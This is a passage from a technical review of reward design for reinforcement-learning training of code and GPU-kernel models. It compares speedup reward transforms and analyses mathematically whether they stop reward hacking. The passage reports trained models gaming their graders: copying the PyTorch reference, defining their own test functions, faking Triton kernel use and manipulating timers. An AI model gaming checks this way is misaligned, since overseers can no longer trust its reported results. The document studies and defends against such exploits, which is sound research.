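Unlike Dai and colleagues, this team repeated some runs. The repeats imply a 95% margin of about ±1.1 points for one 7B run on the top-30% measure, so two runs need to differ by about 1.6 points to be distinguishable from noise. The 8-point gap between the gate and the best running-time reward is far larger than that, while the 0.2-point gap between the linear and logarithmic versions is well within the noise.

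The top-30% measure is nearly the same as what the gate rewards, just as CUDA Agent's share of kernels faster than torch.compile is nearly the same as what its reward targets. But the gate also gives better results on the top-50% and top-10% measures.

### Why the running-time rewards failed

Extreme values probably did not cause this failure. The reward depends on running time, not on a ratio to a reference, and every test stops after 10 seconds. Running times map to a bounded range of rewards, so no program's reward can exceed the rest of its group's the way the reward for a 100× speedup can when it is a ratio.

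Timing noise and the problems' different time scales are likelier causes. Suppose the reward falls linearly from 1 at 0 seconds to 0 at 10 seconds. Doubling a program's speed would add 0.3 to its reward if its runtime fell from 6 seconds to 3, but only 0.01 if it fell from 0.2 seconds to 0.1. Because the team doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, the problem with the shorter runtimes would have very little influence on training.

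A logarithmic scale made no measurable difference, even though it values every halving of runtime equally and so should largely fix that problem. Another of the team's runs also counts against time scales as the main explanation. It gave every test on every problem the same 0.5-second limit, regardless of how long each problem ought to take, and still reached 17.5% on the top-30% measure, recovering most of the gate's advantage.

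The limit helped only when it was strict, though. At 2 seconds the result was 10.6%, no better than rewarding running time directly. A stricter rank gate also did better, with 18.4% for a top-50% gate and 11.7% for a top-80% gate.

Chambon and colleagues also varied how sharply the reward responds to rank:

| Reward for correct programs | Top 30% |
|---|---|
| Graded by percentile, from 0.5 to 1 | 10.4% |
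| Graded by percentile, from 0.33 to 1 | 10.7% |
| Graded by percentile, from 0 to 1 | 12.7% |
| 0 if slow, 1 if fast | 17.8% |
| −1 if slow, 1 if fast (the top-30% gate) | 19.1% |

Incorrect programs get −1 in every row, so comparing programs with human solutions, without a gate, accounts for only the rise from about 11% to 12.7%. Most of the gain came from the jump at the threshold.

The team argues that coarse rewards filter out timing noise before it reaches the model, but the weight given to speed could explain much of the same pattern. Moving from the 40th percentile to the 25th adds 0.15 under the widest graded reward and 2 under the gate. The first three rows show that this weight matters, because narrowing the range for speed lowered the result even though the ranking stayed the same. The CUDA Agent comparison has the same ambiguity.

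The jump may also matter less than these single runs suggest. In separate experiments, the team trained eight 7B models with the gate and eight with a graded percentile reward. The gate led by an average of 0.8 to 2.3 points on the top-10% measure, depending on how the team calibrated the human times used for scoring. With the 32B CWM model, the gate reached 30.9% on the top-30% measure and a reward with several speed levels reached 29.8%, a difference within the noise. The team reports the running-time rewards only for the 7B model.

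How a reward combines speed with correctness can matter even more. When rewarded for speed alone, the 7B model stopped producing correct programs. An equal-weight sum of speed and correctness reached 15.1% on the top-30% measure but lowered correctness from 46.2% to 35.8%. On CWM 32B, the same sum did about as well as the gate on speed (31.0%) and lowered correctness by about two points.

All these percentages depend on the calibration, which corrects for changes in machine speed. Under one plausible calibration, 41.1% of a gate-trained model's programs ranked in the top 10%, but under another only 5.8% did. The models stayed in much the same order, but the relative gaps between them changed. For CWM 32B, the correctness-only model was 33% below the gate-trained one under a lenient calibration and 59% below it under a stricter one. The 42% shortfall for running-time rewards is therefore reliable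 evidence of how the methods rank, but a much less reliable estimate of the gap between them.

### RLPF's runtime-only baseline

Jing and colleagues compared a runtime-only reward with their own, which scales speed by the gap to an expert program. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B with GRPO for five epochs on 1,413 tasks and tested it on 306 others. In the table, "gap closed" is the average share of the distance from the baseline program to the expert one that the model's programs covered, counting failures as zero.

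| Reward | Correct | Faster than baseline | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.1% | 8.2% | 8.1% |
| Correctness only | 50.0% | 31.7% | 29.0% |
| Runtime only | 37.9% | 31.7% | 24.7% |
| RLPF without steps for failed programs | 39.5% | 31.1% | 24.2% |
| RLPF without the bonus for beating the baseline | 40.5% | 32.0% | 25.4% |
| RLPF without the bonus for matching the expert | 39.9% | 31.1% | 25.1% |
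| Full RLPF | 54.6% | 46.4% | 38.6% |

Full RLPF beats the runtime-only reward by 14 points on the gap closed, but most of that comes from writing more correct programs. Among correct programs, the average gap closed is 71% for full RLPF and 65% for runtime only. If the runtime-only model had kept its 65% and matched RLPF's correctness, it would have scored about 35.5%, which removes roughly three quarters of the difference. (The two models solve different tasks, so this is only a rough split.)

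The fairest test of the bounded speed measure is the version of RLPF without the small rewards for failed programs that compile or run. It closed 24.2% of the gap, slightly less than the runtime-only reward, so bounding the speed reward had no visible benefit by itself. Because the paper describes the runtime-only reward only as a naive runtime signal, without a formula, it is hard to say how prone to outliers that reward was.

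The other two ablations are reason for caution. Removing a bonus of 0.10 for matching the expert lowered correctness by almost 15 points, even though every correct program still outranked every failed one. Such a large effect from such a small change suggests that results vary a lot from run to run. Jing and colleagues used one shared random seed and acknowledge that the comparison cannot establish that each component is necessary. The full formula also did well when GPT-5.4's programs replaced the expert ones, closing 36.5% of the gap, so its advantage probably doesn't come from a single lucky run.

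The team also tested the models on EffiBench-X, a separate benchmark, comparing running times on problems that both the trained and untrained models solved. Full RLPF made programs 3.9% faster on average and runtime-only training made them 1.1% faster. The paper doesn't establish that either figure is statistically significant.

### The untested caps

The designers of two of the capped logarithmic rewards also ran ablations, but neither set measures what the cap or the logarithm contributes.

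*AMDKernelVault* reports that results depend little on the cap's exact value, but this is a qualitative rating, and the paper doesn't list the caps tried or give speeds for the resulting models. It also says the cap stabilizes late training against noisy speedups above 15×.

Typical speedups in training are well below the cap, so raising it somewhat changes few rewards, and low sensitivity is expected. But without a cap, a false 15× speedup would earn 5.7 for speed instead of 1.5, compared with 1.0 for being correct. The paper gives no result for training without a cap.

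Its other reward ratings concern the training signal, not the finished kernels. For example, partial credit for compiling raised the share of usable gradient from near zero to about 44%. The numerical ablations that measure finished kernels remove repeated attempts or the initial supervised training, but do not change the speed reward.

Mahmud and colleagues removed whole parts of their reward, which consists of an execution reward and a structural score. The execution reward covers compilation, correctness and running time, including the capped logarithm of the speedup. The table shows correctness and geometric mean speedup for the 32-billion-parameter model, with five attempts per task.

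| Test set | Both parts | Execution reward only | Structural score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own C programs | 89%, 11.02× | 81%, 9.3× | 75%, 6.9× |
| BabelTower (C programs) | 94%, 9.02× | 87%, 6.1× | 81%, 4.6× |
| KernelBench | 93%, 6.41× | 84%, 4.3× | 76%, 3.7× |

Both parts help, but the experiment never replaces the capped logarithm with a raw speedup. Surprisingly, training on a score that contains no measured running time raised the speedup on KernelBench from the untrained model's 0.53× to 3.7× (last column). Much of the system's improvement evidently doesn't depend on how it transforms the speedup.

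### What remains mixed together

None of these five papers compares logarithmic, capped, rank-based and threshold rewards in the same harness. Chambon and colleagues come closest, but they start from bounded running times, so their comparison provides little evidence about unbounded speedups. Dai and colleagues use an unbounded speedup but try only one alternative.

Comparing results across papers can't show whether transformed rewards produce faster code either, because the setups differ too much. Dai and colleagues report that CUDA Agent solves 98.8% of KernelBench with a 2.60× speedup over eager mode. Mahmud and colleagues ran CUDA Agent's public code and report 86% and 3.09×. These differences, for the same system on the same benchmark, are larger than the improvement that could be expected from many reward changes.

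At least four differences between a raw speed reward and a thresholded one could explain why the second did better:

- **Outliers.** A few extreme rewards dominate the updates.
- **Room for improvement.** Tasks that allow large speedups count for more than the rest.
- **Timing noise.** Small errors change the raw reward but rarely move a program across a threshold.
- **The weight of speed.** Crossing a threshold earns more, relative to being correct, than a small gain in the raw measure.

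Dai and colleagues changed all four at once. Meta's results make outliers an unlikely cause in that setting and suggest that the weight of speed matters, but they don't separate the effect of that weight from the effect of noise. There is fairly good evidence for well-placed thresholds, because they did better under PPO on GPU kernels and under a form of GRPO on contest programs, but only weak evidence that they did so by controlling outliers. For logarithms and caps, there is hardly any direct evidence either way.

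### An experiment that would separate the causes

A decisive comparison would train the same starting model separately with each of six rewards: correctness only, the raw speedup, its logarithm, the speedup up to a cap, rank within the group, and whether the speedup passes a threshold. Before training, it would sample programs from the starting model and scale each speed reward so that the rewards of ordinary correct programs differ by the same amount on average. Failed programs would score the same amount below the typical correct program under every reward. A seventh reward, the raw speedup with extra weight, would test the last explanation directly.

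The timer should be deterministic, like the simulated processor in TailRL's code experiment, so that the researchers control every error. They could then train each reward under four conditions:

| Condition | Change | What would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Tasks with similar room for improvement, exact timings | The baseline for the other three |
| Outliers | Multiply the speedup of a random 1% of correct programs by 100 | The raw ratio falls behind here but not in the clean condition |
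| Noise | Multiply every speedup by a random error of about 30% | Thresholds hold up better than the logarithm or rank |
| Uneven tasks | Mix in tasks that allow speedups of 50× or more | Rank and thresholds beat the raw ratio even with exact timings |

The false outliers must be random so that the model cannot learn to produce them. Any damage then comes from distorted updates rather than a learned exploit. If the raw speedup ratio produces slower code than transformed rewards even without false outliers, but matches them when speed gets more weight, earlier comparisons probably measured the effect of that weight rather than the effect of the transformation.

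The algorithm matters too, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which limits the effect of a lone outlier, while the leave-one-out baseline has no such limit. Testing seven rewards under four conditions with both algorithms, three times each, takes 168 runs. If the runs varied as much as Meta's 7B models did, averages of three would show differences of about 0.9 points. Chambon and colleagues used 64 H100 processors for about a day for a run of that size, so the whole experiment would cost roughly $500,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. A smaller model would make it much cheaper.

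Each reward tends to do well on the measure closest to it, so the researchers would have to report several: the arithmetic and geometric means, the time saved on a fixed workload, and the share of programs above a few thresholds. They would compute these from fresh, exact timings for both a single attempt and the best of 16.

Before running new experiments, any team that has trained on the raw ratio can use its saved rewards to calculate how much of each update came from the top 1% of programs. If that share was small in Dai and colleagues' raw-ratio run, outliers cannot explain why 60.4% of kernels were faster than torch.compile instead of 96.8%.

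## Can a reward transform stop an exploit from being learned?

Logarithms, caps, ranks and thresholds all preserve order, so a program with a higher measured speedup than another gets at least as high a reward. This limits their value to a team that doesn't expect them to produce faster code but uses them for safety, hoping that the model won't learn an exploit that earns less.

Under any of these transforms, an exploit with the highest measured speedup in its group therefore gets at least as high a reward as every legitimate program in the group. Under GRPO and the leave-one-out baseline, the advantages in a group sum to zero, so the highest one can't be negative. The update either reinforces the exploit or, if all the rewards are equal, does nothing. PPO behaves the same way unless its critic predicts a higher reward than the exploit gets.

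A reward transform can change the size of the update toward the exploit, but not its direction. How much the size changes depends on the training algorithm.

### Two kinds of program

In the simplest case, a fraction $p$ of the group exploits the harness, and each of those programs earns $\Delta$ more than the honest ones, which all earn the same. The group's mean is then $p\Delta$ above the honest reward, and its standard deviation is $\Delta\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. GRPO gives

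$$A_{\text{exploit}} = \frac{(1-p)\,\Delta}{\Delta\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{honest}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

The gap $\Delta$ cancels, so the advantages depend only on how common the exploit is. The table shows one exploit with a measured speedup of 100× among seven legitimate kernels at 1×.

| Reward | Gap $\Delta$ | Exploit's advantage, GRPO | Exploit's advantage, leave-one-out |
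|---|---|---|---|
| Raw speedup | 99 | 2.65 | 99 |
| Natural logarithm | 4.6 | 2.65 | 4.6 |
| Cap at 3× | 2 | 2.65 | 2 |
| LEAP's rank formula, applied to speed | 1.14 | 2.65 | 1.14 |

Under GRPO, none of the transforms makes a difference here. When the honest speedups vary, a transform can lower the exploit's advantage somewhat. In the earlier eight-kernel example, the 2× cap lowered it from 2.65 to 2.00.

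Without the division, the gap matters a great deal. Treat the choice between exploiting and not exploiting as a single adjustable number, the log-odds of $p$. In a large group, the expected policy gradient pushes that number up by

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)} \ \text{ under GRPO}, \qquad \Delta\,p(1-p) \ \text{ without the division.}$$

At the same learning rate, an undivided algorithm would therefore take about 21 times as many updates to spread this exploit with the logarithm as with the raw ratio, and about 50 times as many with the cap. A higher learning rate could offset this delay, but the exploit's lead would still be smaller relative to honest gains. The lead is 99 times what an honest kernel gains by going from 1× to 2× with the raw ratio, 6.6 times with the logarithm, and twice with the cap.

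Slowing the exploit's spread gives engineers more time to find it, but training still reinforces the exploit as long as the group contains both programs that use it and programs that don't.

The one exception is tasks where legitimate programs already reach the cap. The exploit earns the same reward as they do, so it gets no extra reinforcement. But on those tasks, further real speedups also earn no additional reward.

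### When every honest attempt fails

An exploit can dominate a group without a large speedup. In early experiments, the *Kevin* team trained a 7-billion-parameter model that was too weak to write working CUDA kernels for many tasks. The model learned to copy the PyTorch reference, fall back on it through error-handling code, or inherit its method. The team suggests that these programs were probably the only ones with a positive reward, and that GRPO's normalization then reinforced them disproportionately.

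The two-type formula shows how large that effect can be. A copy of the reference runs at about 1×, so it earns about 1.3 under Kevin's formula, which is not an outlier. But if the other 15 programs in the group fail and earn zero, $p$ is 1/16 and the copy's advantage is $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.87$, the maximum for a group of 16. A pass/fail reward or a capped speedup would give it the same advantage.

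If half the group had succeeded, each success would have received an advantage of 1, so the lone success gets almost four times as much. Without the division, the two advantages under a pass/fail reward would be 0.94 and 0.5, a ratio of about two. The division therefore roughly doubles the advantage of a rare success relative to a common one. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division helped with dense, noisy rewards but made little difference with sparse, noise-free ones.

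This kind of credit adds up over many updates. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) analyses GRPO with rewards of 0 and 1 and proves that, under mild assumptions, the probability of success converges to a value above that of the original model. Success here means passing the grader, so if a model can pass only by copying the reference, the theorem describes how GRPO makes copying more common.

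Kevin's first remedy was a stronger starting model, QwQ-32B, which could write some working kernels without an exploit. This adds successful programs to the group, which no transform of the speedup can do. If eight legitimate kernels pass at about the same speed as the copy, nine of the 16 programs succeed and the copy's advantage falls from 3.87 to 0.88. The stronger model still used shortcuts, such as fusing simple operations while leaving an expensive convolution to PyTorch, which led to the team's rule against PyTorch operators.

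### After the exploit takes over

Under GRPO, the update to the log-odds of exploiting is largest when half the programs exploit, and it shrinks as the exploit becomes universal. Once every program in the group exploits and earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero. The model then keeps producing the exploit because the reward provides no gradient against it. This can look like ordinary convergence, since rewards are high and updates are small.

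Fixing the harness may not help once all 16 programs in a group use the exploit. If a new check gives them all a reward of zero, their rewards are still equal, so their advantages are still zero. Even a large penalty has no effect if every program in the group receives it. Under GRPO or the leave-one-out baseline, the model can't learn from the reward until it writes at least one program that scores differently. Under PPO, the critic would still predict high rewards for a while, so the exploits would get negative advantages until it adjusted. A team that finds a widespread exploit may therefore do better to return to an earlier version of the model than to continue from the current one.

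### Scoring an exploit below a failure

To discourage an exploit, a reward has to change how the exploit ranks against other outcomes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, tested how low it needs to rank. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on LeetCode programming problems, where it could pass by defining its own test function, which the grader ran. The grader gave 3.5 to a program that passed and 0.5 to one that compiled but failed. Running the problem's real test suite, a stronger check, could show whether a pass was genuine.

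If a group contains only exploits and failures, giving caught exploits the failure reward of 0.5 makes all the rewards equal, so the group pushes the policy neither toward the exploit nor away from it. A reward of −2.5 is as far below the failure reward as a pass is above it, so it exactly reverses every advantage. A discounted reward between 0.5 and 3.5 still leaves the exploits with positive advantages. Logarithms and caps act as discounts of this kind.

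Every run lasted 40 steps and started from a model that exploited the grader in about 24% of its programs. With no checking, the exploit rate over the last ten steps was 53%. When the strong check was applied to every passing program and a caught exploit earned the same reward as a failure, three runs ended at 1%, 8% and 21%. When a caught exploit earned −2.5 instead, exploits disappeared and attempts fell to 0.12% or less.

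The penalty's sign mattered much more than its size. In one run, a reward of −0.25 also suppressed the exploits. The two-type formula would predict this, because GRPO's division cancels the size of the reward gap for penalties as it does for positive rewards.

The team also tested checking only a third of the passing programs. Checking groups with the fewest passes first brought exploits close to zero within about ten steps in all three runs. Checking groups in random order, with the same penalty, left exploits at 36–52%. This is probably because the formula gives the largest advantage to an exploit with few other successes in its group, so catching it removes the most reinforcement. Checking the groups with the fewest passes first still failed when the team could check only 10% of passing programs.

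These tasks were pass/fail and the strong check was reliable, so the percentages may not carry over to GPU timing, but the arithmetic does. Kevin's reward is zero for both a broken kernel and one that calls forbidden PyTorch operators. If every other program in the group fails, that rule stops reinforcing the shortcut but doesn't discourage it. It discourages the shortcut only when the group also contains a program that succeeds without it.

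### Heavy-tailed errors and a penalty for drifting

Many training setups have another safeguard, a penalty for departing from the original model. Write $\pi_0$ for that model, $\pi$ for the one in training and $U$ for the measured reward. Training then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

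The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero if the model hasn't changed from $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly changes are penalized. The penalty is meant to keep the model close enough to $\pi_0$ that it can't make much use of errors in the reward.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when rewards are heavy-tailed, keeping a model's KL divergence from the original model small does not limit its mean reward. Their theorem assumes that the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, and that the reward depends only on the finished text. Then for any target $M$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, some model has a mean reward above $M$ and a KL divergence from the original below $\varepsilon$.

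The proof constructs such a model by moving a small amount of probability onto very high rewards. Suppose the original model's speedups follow a Pareto distribution, $P(S>s) = s^{-2}$ for $s \ge 1$, with a mean of 2×. A speedup above 1,000× then has a probability of one in a million. Raising that probability to 1% lifts the mean to about 22×, at a divergence of only 0.08. Raising the probability of a speedup above 1,000,000× to one in 100,000 instead lifts the mean by about the same amount, at a divergence more than 500 times smaller. If those speedups come from a broken timer, the code is no faster than before.

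The theorem holds even if the measurement error depends on the program's true quality, but the paper's reassuring result requires the two to be independent. If they are also both light-tailed, and true quality has no upper limit, then the optimal model's true quality grows without bound as $\beta$ approaches zero. Independence is implausible for exploits, because the large error from hiding work from the timer results from how the model wrote the program.

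Kwa and colleagues tested two learned reward models, which score text by predicting human preferences, and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. A measured speedup can have a heavy tail because it divides by the measured time. If an exploit makes the timer stop at a random moment, with every moment up to the reference's time equally likely, the measured speedup exceeds $s$ with probability $1/s$, a tail so heavy that the mean is infinite.

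The theorem proves only that bad models with a low penalty exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow during training. Sampling is another obstacle, because a policy gradient can only reinforce programs that the model writes. In the Pareto example, the model would produce a speedup above 1,000,000× once in a trillion attempts, too rarely for any training run to find it.

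Some kernel training has no such penalty. Kevin's team set its weight to zero so that the model could move freely. They had tried weights of 0.001 and 0.01 to stop the model from producing nonsense late in training, but the penalty only slowed learning.

### What a logarithm or a cap does to the optimum

If a best model exists under the penalty, it has a simple form. It multiplies each program's original probability by an exponential in the reward $r(y)$ and rescales the results to sum to 1:

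$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

For a heavy-tailed reward, $Z$ is infinite at every $\beta$. There is then no best model, since the objective can always go higher.

A logarithm changes this. If speedups have a Pareto tail with index $\alpha$, so that $P(S>s)=s^{-\alpha}$, then

$$P(\ln S > x) = P(S > e^x) = e^{-\alpha x}.$$

The log-speedup has an exponential tail, which is light. Since $e^{(\ln S)/\beta} = S^{1/\beta}$, the normalizing constant is

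$$Z = \mathbb{E}\big[S^{1/\beta}\big] = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha - 1/\beta} \qquad\text{if } \beta > \frac{1}{\alpha},$$

and infinite otherwise. The logarithm therefore makes the problem well defined only if the penalty is strong enough. The base of the logarithm matters here too: with base 2 the rewards are 1.44 times larger, so $\beta$ must exceed $1.44/\alpha$.

Even then, the best model produces more extreme speedups than the original. Its speedups still follow a Pareto distribution, but with the smaller index $\alpha - 1/\beta$. With $\alpha = 2$ and a penalty weight of $\beta = 1$, the chance of a measured speedup above 100× rises from 0.01% to 1%. With $\beta = 0.6$ it rises to about 22%, and at $\beta = 0.5$ no best model exists. Kevin's team tried weights far below 0.5, although they aren't directly comparable because GRPO rescales rewards before adding the penalty.

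A cap on the reward solves the existence problem. If no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$, then $Z$ is at most $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$, which is finite for every positive $\beta$. Kwa and colleagues also note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. With a cap, the model can't keep gaining by making a rare exploit more extreme, but it can still gain by exploiting more often.

The next table compares an exploit measured at 100×, the highest value the harness can report in this example, with an honest kernel measured at 1.2×. It shows how much the best model multiplies the odds of writing the exploit rather than the honest kernel.

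| Reward | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Raw speedup | about $10^{43}$ | about $10^{429}$ |
| Natural logarithm | 83 | about $10^{19}$ |
| Cap at 3× | 6 | 66 million |
| Raw speedup, exploit caught and scored 0 | 0.3 | 0.000006 |

With a cap and a strong penalty, an exploit that starts out a million times rarer than the honest kernel stays very rare. With the weaker penalty, it ends up 66 times as common as the honest kernel. The exploit becomes less likely than it was at the start only if it is caught.

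Kwa and colleagues acknowledge a familiar drawback of bounding a reward when its large values are real. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped profits would have no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses.

### Measured exploit rates

No study discussed here trains the same model with raw, logarithmic, capped and ranked speedups and counts how often each version exploits the harness. The available measurements mostly concern checks, and the reward transform either stays fixed or changes along with everything else.

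Liu and colleagues capped the speedup at 3× throughout their work on Dr. Kernel, so the fall in its exploit rate on Level 2, from about 20% to about 3%, doesn't show the effect of a reward transform. On Level 1, the trained model had an exploit rate of 1.7%, compared with about 10% for AutoTriton. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of Dr. Kernel's execution check, and Liu and colleagues don't report an exploit rate for the run without it.

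AutoTriton's reward did not include speedup, yet Woo and colleagues found that the model wrote more programs that only appeared to use a Triton kernel than its base model did. Having no large reward values to shrink evidently didn't prevent this, although the supervised stage of AutoTriton's training could have contributed to the increase.

Woo and colleagues came closest to varying the reward while tracking exploits. They kept a 2× cap and all their checks in place, and varied the share of the reward that depended on speed from none to all. At every setting, the model wrote at least one valid program for 100% of Level 1 tasks. But it had ten attempts per task, so it could have used exploits in nine of them and still scored 100%.

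The kinds of exploit that appear in training also limit what a transform could achieve. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) identifies six, and at least four of them still use the standard library for the actual computation, for example by running a custom kernel and ignoring its output. The measured speedups from these exploits are usually near 1×, so a cap usually wouldn't reduce their reward.

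Extreme values are more common in *SOL-ExecBench*, which tested coding agents without training them on its harness. About half of the submissions it rejected, 301 of 589, manipulated the timing or replayed stored output. A cap would shrink the reward for these submissions but barely change it for the lower-precision kernels that made up most of the rest.

Researchers could easily test this directly by planting a known flaw in a timing harness, labeling every program with a hidden check that never affects the reward, and training the same model with each transform. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* already labels programs this way to measure its exploit rates. If the two-type calculation is right, the exploit should spread at nearly the same rate with every transform under GRPO. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, it should spread much more slowly with a cap than with the raw ratio.
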